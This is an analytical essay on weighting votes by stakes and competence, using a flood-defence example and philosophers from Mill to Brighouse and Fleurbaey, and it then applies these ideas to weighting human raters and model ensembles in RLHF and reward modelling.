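For Brighouse and Fleurbaey, *moral competence* includes the ability to recognize and promote one's own interests and the ability and inclination to act on the interests of others. They consider making power proportional to both stakes and moral competence. They object that any measure of moral competence would be highly controversial, and that a publicly acknowledged low rating would seriously harm most people's interest in being recognized as autonomous moral agents.

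They propose a competence threshold that a society can defend publicly, above which differences in competence don't affect anyone's power. Age is an acceptable threshold for children because most of them mature at similar ages, so it carries no stigma, and because a child risks more by getting a right too early than by waiting for it. Convicted criminals keep a stake in decisions that will affect them after their release, so taking away their votes is usually unjustified. Excluding people with cognitive disabilities seems unavoidable only for those who can't assess and advance their own interests.

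A person's stakes determine the size of her share of power. If she is below the threshold, she gets power in proportion to her competence, and a trustee gets the rest of her share. The trustee should be whoever is most likely to take correct account of her interests. This arrangement rests on a more basic principle: "All individuals should have their interests effectively represented in proportion to their stakes."

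Suppose one of the three residents is a child with the usual stake of 4. The basin is better for her and one other resident, and the embankment is better for the third resident and both engineers. If the town ignores the child's share, the embankment wins by 6 to 4. If a trustee casts it correctly, the basin wins by 8 to 6, which is also how the total interests compare.

Weights of *s*(2*q* − 1) involve no trustee, so part of an unreliable voter's stake goes unused. This is right only if nobody else knows anything about her interests. Suppose the child judges her own interests with an accuracy of 0.6, and a trustee independently judges them with an accuracy of 0.9. Both are judging the same question, what is good for her, so the formula for groups that share an interest applies to them, with her stake of 4 as the total. The trustee's choice should receive a weight of about 3.4 if they agree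 and 2.9 if they disagree.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't specify a measure of competence. If the child keeps a fraction 2*q* − 1 of her share of 4, she has 0.8 and the trustee has 3.2. The trustee's choice then gets a net weight of 4 if they agree and 2.4 if they disagree, which is close to the best rule. Without the trustee, only 0.8 of the child's stake of 4 would count.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would not give parents extra votes on the main political issues, even though parents are often good trustees. Parents know their children's short-term interests well but have no special insight into their long-term political interests, so Brighouse and Fleurbaey would spread children's representation equally over the whole electorate.

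That could go wrong in a local decision. Suppose three children, each with a stake of 4, live on the flood plain in addition to the five adults. Spreading their 12 units equally among the adults gives each engineer a weight of 3.4 and each resident 6.4. Two residents then have 12.8 against 13.2 for the other three adults, so the result is simple majority rule. By Brighouse and Fleurbaey's own criterion, the residents are probably better trustees for the children than the engineers are.

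### Mill's plural votes and their limit

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, John Stuart Mill argues that competence should count in the vote itself. When two people with a joint interest disagree, one has to give way, and Mill thinks it worse for the wiser person to yield than for the more ignorant one. But if a matter concerns only one of them, that person may follow her own opinion however much wiser the other is. Mill considers national affairs a joint concern, so he thinks everyone should have a vote and some people should have more than one.

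Mill would prefer to test education directly through a trustworthy general examination. Without one, he suggests using occupation as a rough test and giving extra votes to people such as foremen, bankers, members of the professions and university graduates. He would also let anyone, however poor, earn the same votes by passing a voluntary examination. He rejects property as a test, except as a stopgap, because wealth depends more on accident than on merit. Even so, he assumes that an employer is on average more intelligent than a labourer, which illustrates why Brighouse and Fleurbaey doubt that the public would accept a ranking of competent adults.

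He also limits the extra votes so that the educated can never outweigh the rest of the community and pass laws in favour of their own class. The case for the weights therefore depends on a joint interest, and the limit protects people if their interests diverge.

In the five-person flood case, this limit keeps an engineer's weight below 1.5 times a resident's, so plural voting gives the same result as simple majority.

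Plural votes can matter more in larger groups. Suppose there are 200 engineers and 300 residents, and each engineer has 1.4 votes. The engineers still can't win alone, but if they all agree, they need only 11 residents to join them, compared with 51 under equal votes.

Turner (2024), in *What justifies electoral voice?*, argues that Mill saw two purposes in a vote. It influences policy, which calls for competence, and it communicates a person's interests and perspective, which doesn't. On this reading, the second purpose is a reason to give a vote even to somebody who knows nothing. Turner doubts that a voter's own interest could by itself explain why she must have some say but no more than her competence allows, because a voter who systematically votes against her interests would be better off with no vote.

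Turner's interpretation relies on representatives who listen to their voters and then deliberate. In a direct vote on flood defences, a ballot marked "embankment" shows very little about a resident's life. If people need competence to influence policy but not to communicate their interests, the town has a reason to hear from everyone before it votes.

### Letting voters weight one another

*Democratically Elected Aristocracies* (Heyd and Segal 2002) avoids an official test of competence by letting citizens choose the weights. Citizens first propose a weight for each category of people on a particular issue, with the average weight per person fixed at 1. The average of their proposals becomes each category's weight, and everyone then votes on the issue.

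In Heyd and Segal's scheme, people can propose extra weight for any reason, including stakes and knowledge. For example, in a city-wide referendum on rebuilding downtown Manhattan, some voters might want to give local residents an extra vote because they know the area better. Heyd and Segal exclude negative weights because nobody would accept one, and because a person who expected one would have a reason to vote for the option she opposes. They don't intend the scheme for electing representatives, whose power extends over many issues.

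In one of their examples, 20% of the population supports a proposal and 80% opposes it. Of all citizens, 40% think each supporter should have a weight of 5 and each opponent 0, while the other 60% suggest 2.4 and 0.65. The average weights are 3.44 and 0.39, so the proposal passes with about 69% of the total weight. It would have failed narrowly under the weights that the 60% suggested.

Averaging also makes it hard to say what the final weights are for. In the flood case, suppose the engineers believe that everybody's interests coincide and propose log-odds weights, while the residents believe that interests diverge and propose stake weights. On Heyd and Segal's scale, the engineers propose 1.96 for an engineer and 0.36 for a resident, and the residents propose 0.36 and 1.43. Averaged across all the voters, both weights are 1.00 to two decimal places, so the town gets one person, one vote.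 Equal weights might be a sensible hedge, but they result from the number of people on each side, not from an estimate of how likely it is that interests coincide.

The scheme also gives equal votes if everybody assigns all the weight to their own category. For example, members of a category with a fifth of the population propose a weight of 5 for each of its members. Everyone else proposes 0 for them, so the average weight proposed for them is 1. The same is true for a category of any size, so weights can be unequal only if at least some people give weight to other categories.

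### Do unequal votes make unequal citizens?

Some philosophers reject unequal votes whatever their basis. *Relational egalitarians* hold that justice requires people to relate to one another as equals. One of them, Niko Kolodny, writes that "if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say." Elizabeth Anderson also holds that every citizen is entitled to the same number of votes. Li bases a similar conclusion on people's interest in being equal authors of their polity.

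Bengtson (2020), in *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism*, defends stake weights by arguing that people with different voting weights can still relate as moral, epistemic, social and empirical equals, and that unequal weights are sometimes more just from a relational egalitarian point of view. In the flood case, giving the residents' votes more weight needn't imply that the engineers matter less or reason badly, because the difference in weight comes from where people live.

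This reply is much less convincing for competence weights, which are justified on the grounds that some people's judgments are worth less than others'. Mill thinks that only a fool would take offence at this, and that being heard less is quite different from being excluded. Turner quotes the philosopher David Brink on that distinction. Brink asks why people should care so much about being "branded a nobody" and not at all about being branded a lesser somebody.

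Stake weights can also create a hierarchy if the same people always have more at stake, as on a council that decides only about the river. If the weights also give priority to the worse-off, the town has to keep a public record of who is badly off. That record could itself stigmatize people, which is the kind of harm Brighouse and Fleurbaey want to avoid when they refuse to rank competence.

### Three criteria based on interests

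Angell and Huseby compare three ways to weight votes among people whom a decision affects.

- Under Independent Proportionality, which they defend, a person's weight depends only on how much the decision affects her, relative to others.
- Under the Equal Quantum Criterion, proposed by Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, everyone has the same total voting power and divides it among the decisions that affect them.
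- Under the Prioritarian Criterion, their name for Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view, weights also take account of how well off people are.

None of the three gives weight to competence. Angell and Huseby base voting rights on personal autonomy, meaning that people should share in making the collective decisions that affect their lives.

Angell and Huseby illustrate their objection to equalizing people's total voting power with Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Both fall in love with someone in Australia and become equally interested in its border rules. Equal totals would require giving Albert a smaller vote there than Brita, because his French vote already gives him more power over the world. They think this equalizes a resource for its own sake, without regard to how much control people have over their own lives.

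One of their objections to Brighouse and Fleurbaey misreads the formula. They say it gives two equally well-off people equal stakes even if a decision affects one hugely and the other barely. But on a square-root scale, for example, someone whose interests fall from 9 to 4 has a stake of 1, while someone whose interests fall only to 8 has a stake of about 0.17.

A milder version of the objection still holds. On the same scale, a rise from 0 to 1 counts as much as a fall from 9 to 4, so the weights don't simply follow how much a decision affects people. However, Angell and Huseby themselves say that autonomy matters more for people who have little of it, which could lead to a similar transformation.

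They also warn that badly-off people might use their extra votes to elect someone who makes them worse off. That is possible, but different weights would be better only if some people judge their own interests less reliably than others do.

A more serious objection is that prioritarian weights presuppose a theory of justice that citizens haven't voted on. If the town wanted to vote on how much priority to give the worse-off, it would need weights for that vote too, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle can't determine them until that priority is settled. Heyd and Segal stop this regress by giving everyone an equal say over the weights.

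### Experts first, then a vote

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano divides the work between citizens and experts. According to Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *values only voting* (2017), he thinks typical citizens can choose the aims of government but would need expertise in economics, sociology and political science to choose the means. In *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012), he argues that citizens should stay "in the driver's seat" while specialists contribute what they know.

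The economist Robin Hanson would replace the experts with a market. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) proposes a system of government called *futarchy*. Voters express what they want through elected representatives, who define and oversee a measure of national welfare. Traders bet on how high that measure will be with and without a proposed policy, and the government adopts the policy if the market's estimate is higher with it. Hanson told the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy combines people's values and their information, and that he wants to change only how it handles information.

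The flood case shows what a separate stage for sharing information can achieve. Suppose the five people share what they know and then vote with stake weights. The table compares the expected totals with the best possible under log-odds weights, simple majority or stake weights if nobody shares information.

| Situation | Best of the three rules, without sharing | Stake weights, after sharing |
| --- | --- | --- |
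| Common interest | 11.95 | 11.95 |
| Divergent interests, known perfectly | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Divergent interests, known with accuracy 0.9 and 0.6 | 1.5 | 4.8 |

If interests coincide, everyone hears all five opinions and knows how reliable each is. They all vote for the option that log-odds weights would have chosen, so the final weights don't matter. If interests diverge and people know their own, they have nothing to learn and stake weights are already best.

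In the last row, the engineers publish a map of what each defence would do to every street, which raises the residents' accuracy about their own interests from 0.6 to 0.9. The map adds 3.6 to the total of 1.2, while switching from stake weights to equal votes would add only 0.3. This result fits Christiano's view, as reported in *Democratic Justice, Argumentative Dialogue, And Political Legitimacy* (1998), that people have power when they know which policies will promote their interests.

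Sharing also means that the town no longer has to estimate how likely interests are to coincide. Instead, each resident has to judge whether the engineers' advice applies to her, which she may be better placed to do.

The map will contain errors, and it may mislead all the residents at once. If their interests are independent and equally likely to favour either defence, being misled together rather than separately doesn't change the expected total, which depends only on how often each person is misled. But it makes very bad outcomes more likely.

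Dishonesty is a greater danger. Suppose the chief engineer draws the map to favour whichever defence he thinks is better for him, and everybody believes it. He then in effect decides alone, although stake weights give him no voting power, and the expected total falls to 0.8. The town would do better to ignore the map. Brighouse and Fleurbaey call this kind of influence illegitimate, and limiting the engineers' votes doesn't prevent it.

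Voters might also ignore good advice. Guido Pincione and Fernando Tesón argue that American majorities support minimum wages and trade protection despite what economists know about their effects. Christiano replies that economists disagree about minimum wages and some forms of protection, and he thinks their pessimistic conclusion is premature. But he accepts that the division of labour works only if specialists' knowledge reaches the people who make the decisions.

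### When the disputed fact is about people

Engineers can estimate the height of the water without knowing what anybody values. Suppose instead that building the basin would mean moving the residents to new houses uphill, and the town disagrees about whether they would be better off there. Researchers may have studied families who moved elsewhere, but the residents know what they would miss. Staged designs assign questions about consequences to experts and leave questions about interests to the people affected, but whether the residents would be better off is a question about both.

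Christiano doesn't sharply separate the roles of competence and stakes. He thinks one purpose of democratic discussion is to uncover facts about people's interests, and his division of labour includes the local knowledge of those especially affected.

A resident's own judgment should prevail if it is more reliable than the research. Suppose that in a study, 70% of families like Ada's were better off after moving, and the town knows nothing else about Ada except that she votes against moving. Her vote should outweigh the study only if she judges her own interests correctly more than 70% of the time.

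This assumes that Ada hasn't seen the study. If she has, her vote already takes it into account, and the town would count the same evidence twice by adjusting her vote. Showing her the study and then accepting her judgment would usually be simpler.

Under futarchy, the town would instead choose a welfare index, such as the sum of everyone's reported quality of life two years later, and traders would bet on whether moving the residents would raise it. The correct answer is the same for every trader, so stakes have no place in the betting. They enter through the index, which determines how much each person's gains and losses count. An index of property values, for example, would leave out Ada's loss of her neighbours.

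Somebody still has to choose the index. If everyone has an equal vote on it, a majority with little at stake can leave out whatever matters most to the residents of the flood plain. Stake weights address this same problem, which now arises in an earlier vote.

Somebody also has to measure how people fared, and Hanson wants independent agencies to do this, with enough monitoring to deter most corruption. But even an honest agency can observe people only under the policy the town adopts, and it may have to rely on what they say about their own lives. Traders would then forecast those reports, so a group known to complain loudly would have more influence than one that suffered quietly. For the relocation, the town would probably do better to give residents the research and let them decide with votes weighted by stakes, and to use the market for questions like the height of the water.

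## What do these results imply for weighting human feedback to AI systems?

The earlier results favour weighting raters by reliability on factual questions and using weights that depend on stakes where people's interests differ. The comparisons that AI developers usually collect can support reliability weights but not stakes-based ones, because when raters have different values, developers can infer only the product of each rater's precision and stake from their choices.

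### How comparisons train a model

Many developers of language models use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, which scores responses, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. A popular alternative, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected responses.

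Both methods usually rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. If response *x* has value *r*(*x*) and response *y* has value *r*(*y*), a rater prefers *x* with probability

P(*x* over *y*) = σ(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

The function σ is the logistic function. If the values are equal, the probability is 50%. If *x* is better by 1, it is 73%, and if *x* is better by 3, it is 95%.

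*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the standard justification for logistic choice probabilities. Each rater has her own value for each response, adds a random error to each value and picks the response with the higher total. The errors have the same spread for every rater, and if they follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are logistic. Training then pools everyone's choices and fits one score to them, although the raters may have different values. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) also starts from a separate reward function for each rater.

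### Precision as a log-odds weight

Some raters are more careful than others. We can model this by giving rater *i* a *precision* βᵢ, so that she prefers *x* to *y* with probability σ(βᵢ(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*))). A rater with zero precision chooses at random, and one with very high precision almost always picks the better response. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites earlier work that varied this parameter with a rater's expertise, or with signs of difficulty such as the time spent on a comparison.

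Suppose the town in the flood case trains an assistant, and its two engineers and three residents compare two answers about how high the river will rise. One answer is better for everybody, by an amount *d*. Rater *i* picks it with probability *p*ᵢ = σ(βᵢ*d*), so

ln(*p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ)) = βᵢ*d*.

The left-hand side is her log-odds weight. Since *d* is the same for everyone, the best weights are proportional to precision, and the town doesn't need to know *d*. If each answer was equally likely beforehand to be better by any given amount, the answer whose supporters have more total precision is more likely to be better. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) also point out this connection between log-odds weights and the Bradley–Terry model in *Beyond Majority Voting*.

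Precision has an advantage over accuracy as a measure of a rater, because accuracy depends on how hard the questions are. If an engineer has an accuracy of 0.9 and a resident has 0.6, the ratio of their log-odds weights is about 5.4. When the difference between the answers is half as large, their accuracies fall to 0.75 and 0.55, but the ratio is still 5.4. Under the model's assumptions, one weight per rater therefore works for both easy and hard comparisons.

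### Precision or stake?

Now suppose the two answers give different advice. One tells people to leave early when the river rises, and the other tells them to stay and protect their property. Some raters are better off with the first answer and others with the second. The size of the difference for rater *i* is her stake, *s*ᵢ, and she picks the answer that is better for her with probability

*q*ᵢ = σ(βᵢ*s*ᵢ).

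Because precision and stake appear only as a product, a careful rater with a small stake can make the same choices, on average, as an erratic rater with a large stake.

| | Precision β | Stake *s* | β × *s* | *q* | Best weight, *s*(2*q* − 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful rater | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Erratic rater | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.88 | 3.05 |

The last column uses the best weight for people with independent interests. The erratic rater should count eight times as much as the careful one, but the town could not tell which rater is which from any number of ordinary comparisons.

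When raters all judge a common value, the ambiguity between the scale of the rewards and the raters' precision doesn't affect the ratios between their weights. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates rewards and crowdworkers' precision together, and notes that doubling all rewards while halving everyone's precision leaves the predictions unchanged. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves a similar result for experts whose precision can be negative. There the scaling factor can also be negative, so the choices alone don't show whether the raters are mostly right or mostly wrong, and the model's answer depends on where training starts.

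If raters have their own values, each rater's weight has a separate unknown scaling factor, so the ratios between weights could be anything. Relative precision is measurable only because the common-value model assumes that all raters are judging the same quantity.

Standard methods resolve the ambiguity by assumption. If each rater contributes the same number of choices, pooled training favours the response that raters choose more often, so each rater's true preference counts in proportion to 2*q* − 1. If everyone has a precision of 1, a resident with a stake of 4 counts only about twice as much as an engineer with a stake of 1.

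A developer could instead fit a separate reward to each rater and add up the rewards. With precision fixed at 1, the fitted difference for each rater is βᵢ*s*ᵢ. The sum correctly ranks the responses by total interests if all raters are equally precise. Otherwise, more precise raters count for too much, and the two raters in the table would have equal influence.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a more efficient way to fit individual rewards, in which raters share a few basic reward functions but weight them differently. The ambiguity remains, because doubling all of a rater's weights changes her choices in the same way as doubling her precision.

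Very large stakes are hard to measure even if raters are equally precise. When β × *s* is 10, a rater picks the response that is worse for her only about once in 22,000 comparisons. A realistic dataset could not distinguish her from someone with ten times her stake.

### The same problem in choice statistics

Statisticians who study how people choose between routes, appliances or holiday sites have the same problem. Their models explain choices by attributes such as price and travel time, and each attribute has a coefficient that measures how much it matters. A *scale* parameter, which is larger when choices are less random, multiplies all the coefficients. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* shows that the data determine only the product of the scale and each coefficient, so researchers commonly set the scale to 1. Bierlaire warns that the scale still exists even though researchers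 can't estimate it from the data.

Some researchers have tried to estimate differences in scale between people separately from differences in what they value. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that these attempts are misguided. The more elaborate models sometimes fit the data better, but only because they allow more flexible distributions of the products of scale and preference coefficients.

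*Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) gives an example about energy-efficient appliances. Suppose buyers who respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond strongly to cheap loans, with a correlation of 0.3. Some people may like both incentives, others may want rebates because they dislike borrowing, and some may choose less randomly than others. The correlation combines all three effects, and the data can't show how much each contributes.

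Ratios within one person's choices do not have this problem, because the scale cancels out. A resident's choices can show how much extra tax she would pay for a lower flood risk. But that amount measures her stake in money, and money is worth more to some people than to others.

### Data that would separate them

Three kinds of extra data could help, although repeating a comparison doesn't help by itself. The table shows what we would learn from each kind about the careful and erratic raters.

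| Extra data | Careful rater | Erratic rater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same comparison twice: chance of giving the same answer | 79% | 79% |
| Questions with known answers, where the better response leads by 1: chance of being right | 98% | 62% |
| An outside measure of stake | 0.5 | 4 |

Repeating a comparison gives a better estimate of *q*, which again depends only on the product, but it also helps distinguish errors from stable disagreement. If a resident rejects the majority's choice nine times out of ten, she probably has a different view and isn't just careless.

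Questions with known answers measure a rater's precision directly. If the product of stake and precision is 2, dividing it by a precision of 4 or 0.5 gives a stake of 0.5 or 4. This works only if a rater is as precise about her own interests as about the test questions, on a comparable scale. An engineer might answer every question about rivers correctly and still be unsure whether he would want to leave home early.

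An outside measure, such as a flood map, gives a rater's stake without relying on the rater's choices. There is also no need to ask raters how much they care, since that would give them a reason to exaggerate.

Other questions can help show how strong a preference is. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that two absolute thresholds can determine both the average value of a response and the spread of its values, which comparisons alone cannot. For example, if the values follow a normal distribution and exceed 0 with probability 0.84 and 1 with probability 0.5, their average is 1 and their standard deviation is about 1. One could ask each rater similar questions, such as whether a response is "acceptable" or "excellent". But comparing raters' stakes this way requires assuming that these words mean the same to all of them.

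*ResponseRank* (2025) also uses information about the strength of preferences, which helps estimate utilities from limited data. It still determines utilities only up to a constant, and comparing items is meaningful only if similar training comparisons connect them.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) uses scores from 0 to 100 that 1,394 people gave to model responses. It fits a line for each rater, whose slope shows how many points the rater adds when the reward model's score rises by one unit. It then moves each line towards the average, further when there is less data about that rater. This reduces the typical error in predicting a rater's scores from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.6%.

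Ratings, unlike comparisons, can separate noise from slope, because the scatter of a rater's scores around her line shows how erratic she is. But a steep slope may mean that the rater cares more about the difference between responses, or just that she uses more of the scale. Raj treats the slope as a matter of calibration. That makes sense for predicting scores, but a developer who equalized the slopes before adding up people's ratings would also remove any real differences in stakes.

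### Estimating reliability from disagreement

When nobody knows the correct answers, developers can estimate reliability from how raters disagree. Many such methods descend from one that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to language models. They assume that each comparison has a "latent true preference", which can be either response or a tie. Their algorithm then repeats two steps:

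- It estimates the probability of each possible true preference, given the raters' answers and their estimated error rates.
- It updates each rater's error rates by comparing her answers with those probabilities.

The first step extends the log-odds rule to three possible answers. Once the estimates settle, the algorithm picks the most probable true preference for each comparison and discards the comparison if the most probable answer is a tie. Training then gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. With equally reliable raters, a 3–2 split counts about 58% as much as a unanimous vote of five.

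Huang and colleagues tested this on 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters and on a second dataset of 11,824 comparisons. They trained two language models using three existing methods, with and without the reliability estimates, and measured how often the results beat an older model's answers. Adding the estimates improved 32 of 36 results. For example, one model trained with DPO won 46.6% of difficult comparisons instead of 43.7%. The largest gains came with a training method that had done very badly on the second dataset.

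Some of the reliability estimates are weak. In the first dataset, the lowest scores mostly belonged to raters who had made few comparisons. The second dataset doesn't identify raters, so the researchers used each rating's position in the data in place of the rater's identity. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), which estimates reliability in comparisons of emotion, warns that its coefficient is a model estimate and not an independent measure of accuracy.

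More seriously, the method can treat minority values as errors. Suppose three raters always prefer short answers and two always prefer detailed ones, and every comparison offers one of each. If the algorithm starts from the majority's choices, it will estimate that the first three raters are always right and the other two always wrong. It will then count each vote for the detailed answer as evidence for the short one, which leaves the two raters with less influence than if they had answered at random.

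Huang and colleagues say that their latent preference isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer. Their method treats many comparisons as ambiguous, and in the first dataset it raised the share of ties from 12% under simple aggregation to 29%. But the method discards ties, so the model learns nothing from some of the comparisons on which raters' values may differ most. The benchmarks can't show whether this matters, because they measure general quality and not how well the model serves each group of raters.

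The first part of the method is coherent under the test for hybrid rules when a question has one right answer and raters err independently. It then maximizes the chance of finding that answer if the estimated error rates are correct. This justification does not apply to questions of taste or conflicting interests.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes a different measure of reliability, based on whether a rater gives consistent answers at different times, with different wording and in a different order. Each rater's contribution to training would be proportional to this score. This avoids penalizing raters for disagreeing with the majority, but a consistently mistaken rater gets full weight on a factual question. Even a rater who answers by flipping a coin gets half of full weight, because she agrees with herself half the time.

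When interests differ, a simple correction fixes the second weakness. Let *c* be the chance that a rater gives the same answer twice. If her errors are independent, *c* = *q*² + (1 − *q*)², and therefore

2*q* − 1 = √(2*c* − 1), if *q* is at least one half.

A rater who answers at random gets a factor of zero. One who repeats her own answers 82% of the time gets 0.8, which is correct for *q* = 0.9. The factor is correct only if she doesn't simply remember her first answer and if her settled opinion matches her interests.

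### Combining the answers of several models

Developers increasingly let language models answer or rate the same question and then combine the results. If the question has a correct answer, this is close to Condorcet's problem, and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the usual log-odds weights for two possible answers. With *K* possible answers, Ai and colleagues prove that the best weight for a model with accuracy *p* is

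ln((*K* − 1)*p* / (1 − *p*)),

if the models err independently. They shuffle the answer labels so that each wrong answer is equally likely. On a question with four options, a model with an accuracy of 0.25 is only guessing and gets zero weight. A model with an accuracy of 0.5 gets 1.10, although it would get nothing on a question with two options.

Ai and colleagues estimated the accuracies of four models without an answer key, using how often the models agreed with one another. The table compares weighted voting based on these estimates with majority voting and with the best of the four models, which a developer couldn't identify without an answer key.

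| Task | Majority vote | Estimated best weights | Best single model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting preferences between responses | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Predicting who will leave a maternal health programme | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The improvements are small but statistically significant. On the knowledge questions, the weighted vote did worse than the best model. If the models' errors were independent and their accuracies were estimated correctly, the weighted vote would on average do at least as well as the best model, because the best rule could always follow that model. The likely reasons are shared mistakes or poor accuracy estimates.

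Weights matter more on hard questions. When at least two of the four models chose the same wrong answer, majority voting was right 17% of the time and weighted voting 25%.

If correct answers become available later, a system can learn the weights as it goes. *Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, 2025) presents an algorithm that updates its estimates of each model's accuracy, then searches for the weights that would make the group most accurate. With nine models on mathematical problems, it reached an accuracy of 0.927, compared with 0.604 for another learning algorithm. With five models on yes-or-no questions, the figures were 0.735 and 0.694. The search becomes slow with many models because the number of possible voting patterns doubles with each added model.

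An imperfect judge can also estimate accuracy. *Distributed Weighting of Experts* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) considers five experts with accuracies of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Under log-odds weights, the best expert decides alone and is right 90% of the time, compared with 82% for equal votes. Suppose a judge who is right only 60% of the time estimates each expert's accuracy from how often that expert agrees with the judge. The judge underestimates how much better the best expert is, so the other four together can outvote that expert, but the group is still right 89.8% of the time. A fallible AI judge could also produce useful weights, as long as its mistakes are independent of those of the models it judges.

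Stakes don't belong in any of these formulas, because the models are used to answer one question on other people's behalf. The first task in the table is a partial exception, because a prediction counts as "correct" if it matches the preference recorded in the dataset. Better weights therefore reproduce those preferences more accurately, however much the people who expressed them had at stake.

### Giving affected groups more weight

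Some AI projects have already given affected groups a separate voice. In WeBuildAI, a 2019 project with a food-rescue charity, donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and staff helped build models of their own priorities. The models then voted on where donations should go, and some groups' votes had more weight than others'. In 2023, researchers studying offensive text predicted which group a message targeted and how members of that group would rate it, instead of relying on the majority's rating.

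Members of a targeted group may deserve more weight because they are better at recognizing offensive text or because they have more to lose from it, and these two reasons can lead to different decisions. Suppose 10 of 100 raters belong to the group that a message targets. Eight of these ten want an assistant to refuse to write the message, and so do 30 of the other 90. For competence weights, suppose members judge correctly with probability 0.8 and the others with 0.6. For stake weights, suppose members have ten times as much at stake as the others.

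| Rule | Weight for refusing | Weight for writing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal votes | 38 | 62 |
| Log-odds weights | 23.3 | 27.1 |
| Stake weights | 110 | 80 |

Log-odds weights reduce the majority's lead but don't reverse it. Stake weights reverse it, as they would at any ratio above 5. Only competence should count in deciding whether the message contains a false claim about the group, but stakes should also count in deciding whether people would be better off without such messages.

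Flanigan and colleagues mention several decisions in which one group clearly has more at stake, such as mask rules for people with weak immune systems and wheelchair ramps for people who need them. Rough estimates of stakes could be enough for an assistant's policies on such subjects, as in the flood case.

The raters are also rarely the only people affected. Ten raters may represent a group of millions of users, so their combined weight should reflect the stakes of the whole group. Adding raters from the group would improve the evidence about its interests, but it shouldn't by itself increase the group's total weight.

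### Using both kinds of information

None of these methods adjusts for both a rater's reliability and her stake. A developer could combine them for a question on which interests differ and are independent. First, the developer would ask each rater to repeat some comparisons, to find her consistency *c*. Next, it would estimate her stake *s* from outside evidence, such as whether she lives on a flood plain. Her vote on a new comparison of similar importance would then have a weight of

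*s*√(2*c* − 1).

The careful and erratic raters both have a consistency of 79%, which gives a factor of 0.76. Multiplying this factor by their stakes of 0.5 and 4 gives 0.38 and 3.05, the best weights in the first table. This weighting passes the coherence test because it maximizes the expected total of interests if the estimates are right.

For a factual question, the developer would weight raters by precision alone. Many responses involve both kinds of question. A response about evacuation, for example, might forecast the water level and advise residents when to leave home. If the developer asks only which response is better, raters have to decide how to balance the forecast against the advice. If it asked separately about accuracy and about usefulness to the rater, it could give the engineers' answers more weight on the forecast and the residents' answers more weight on the advice.
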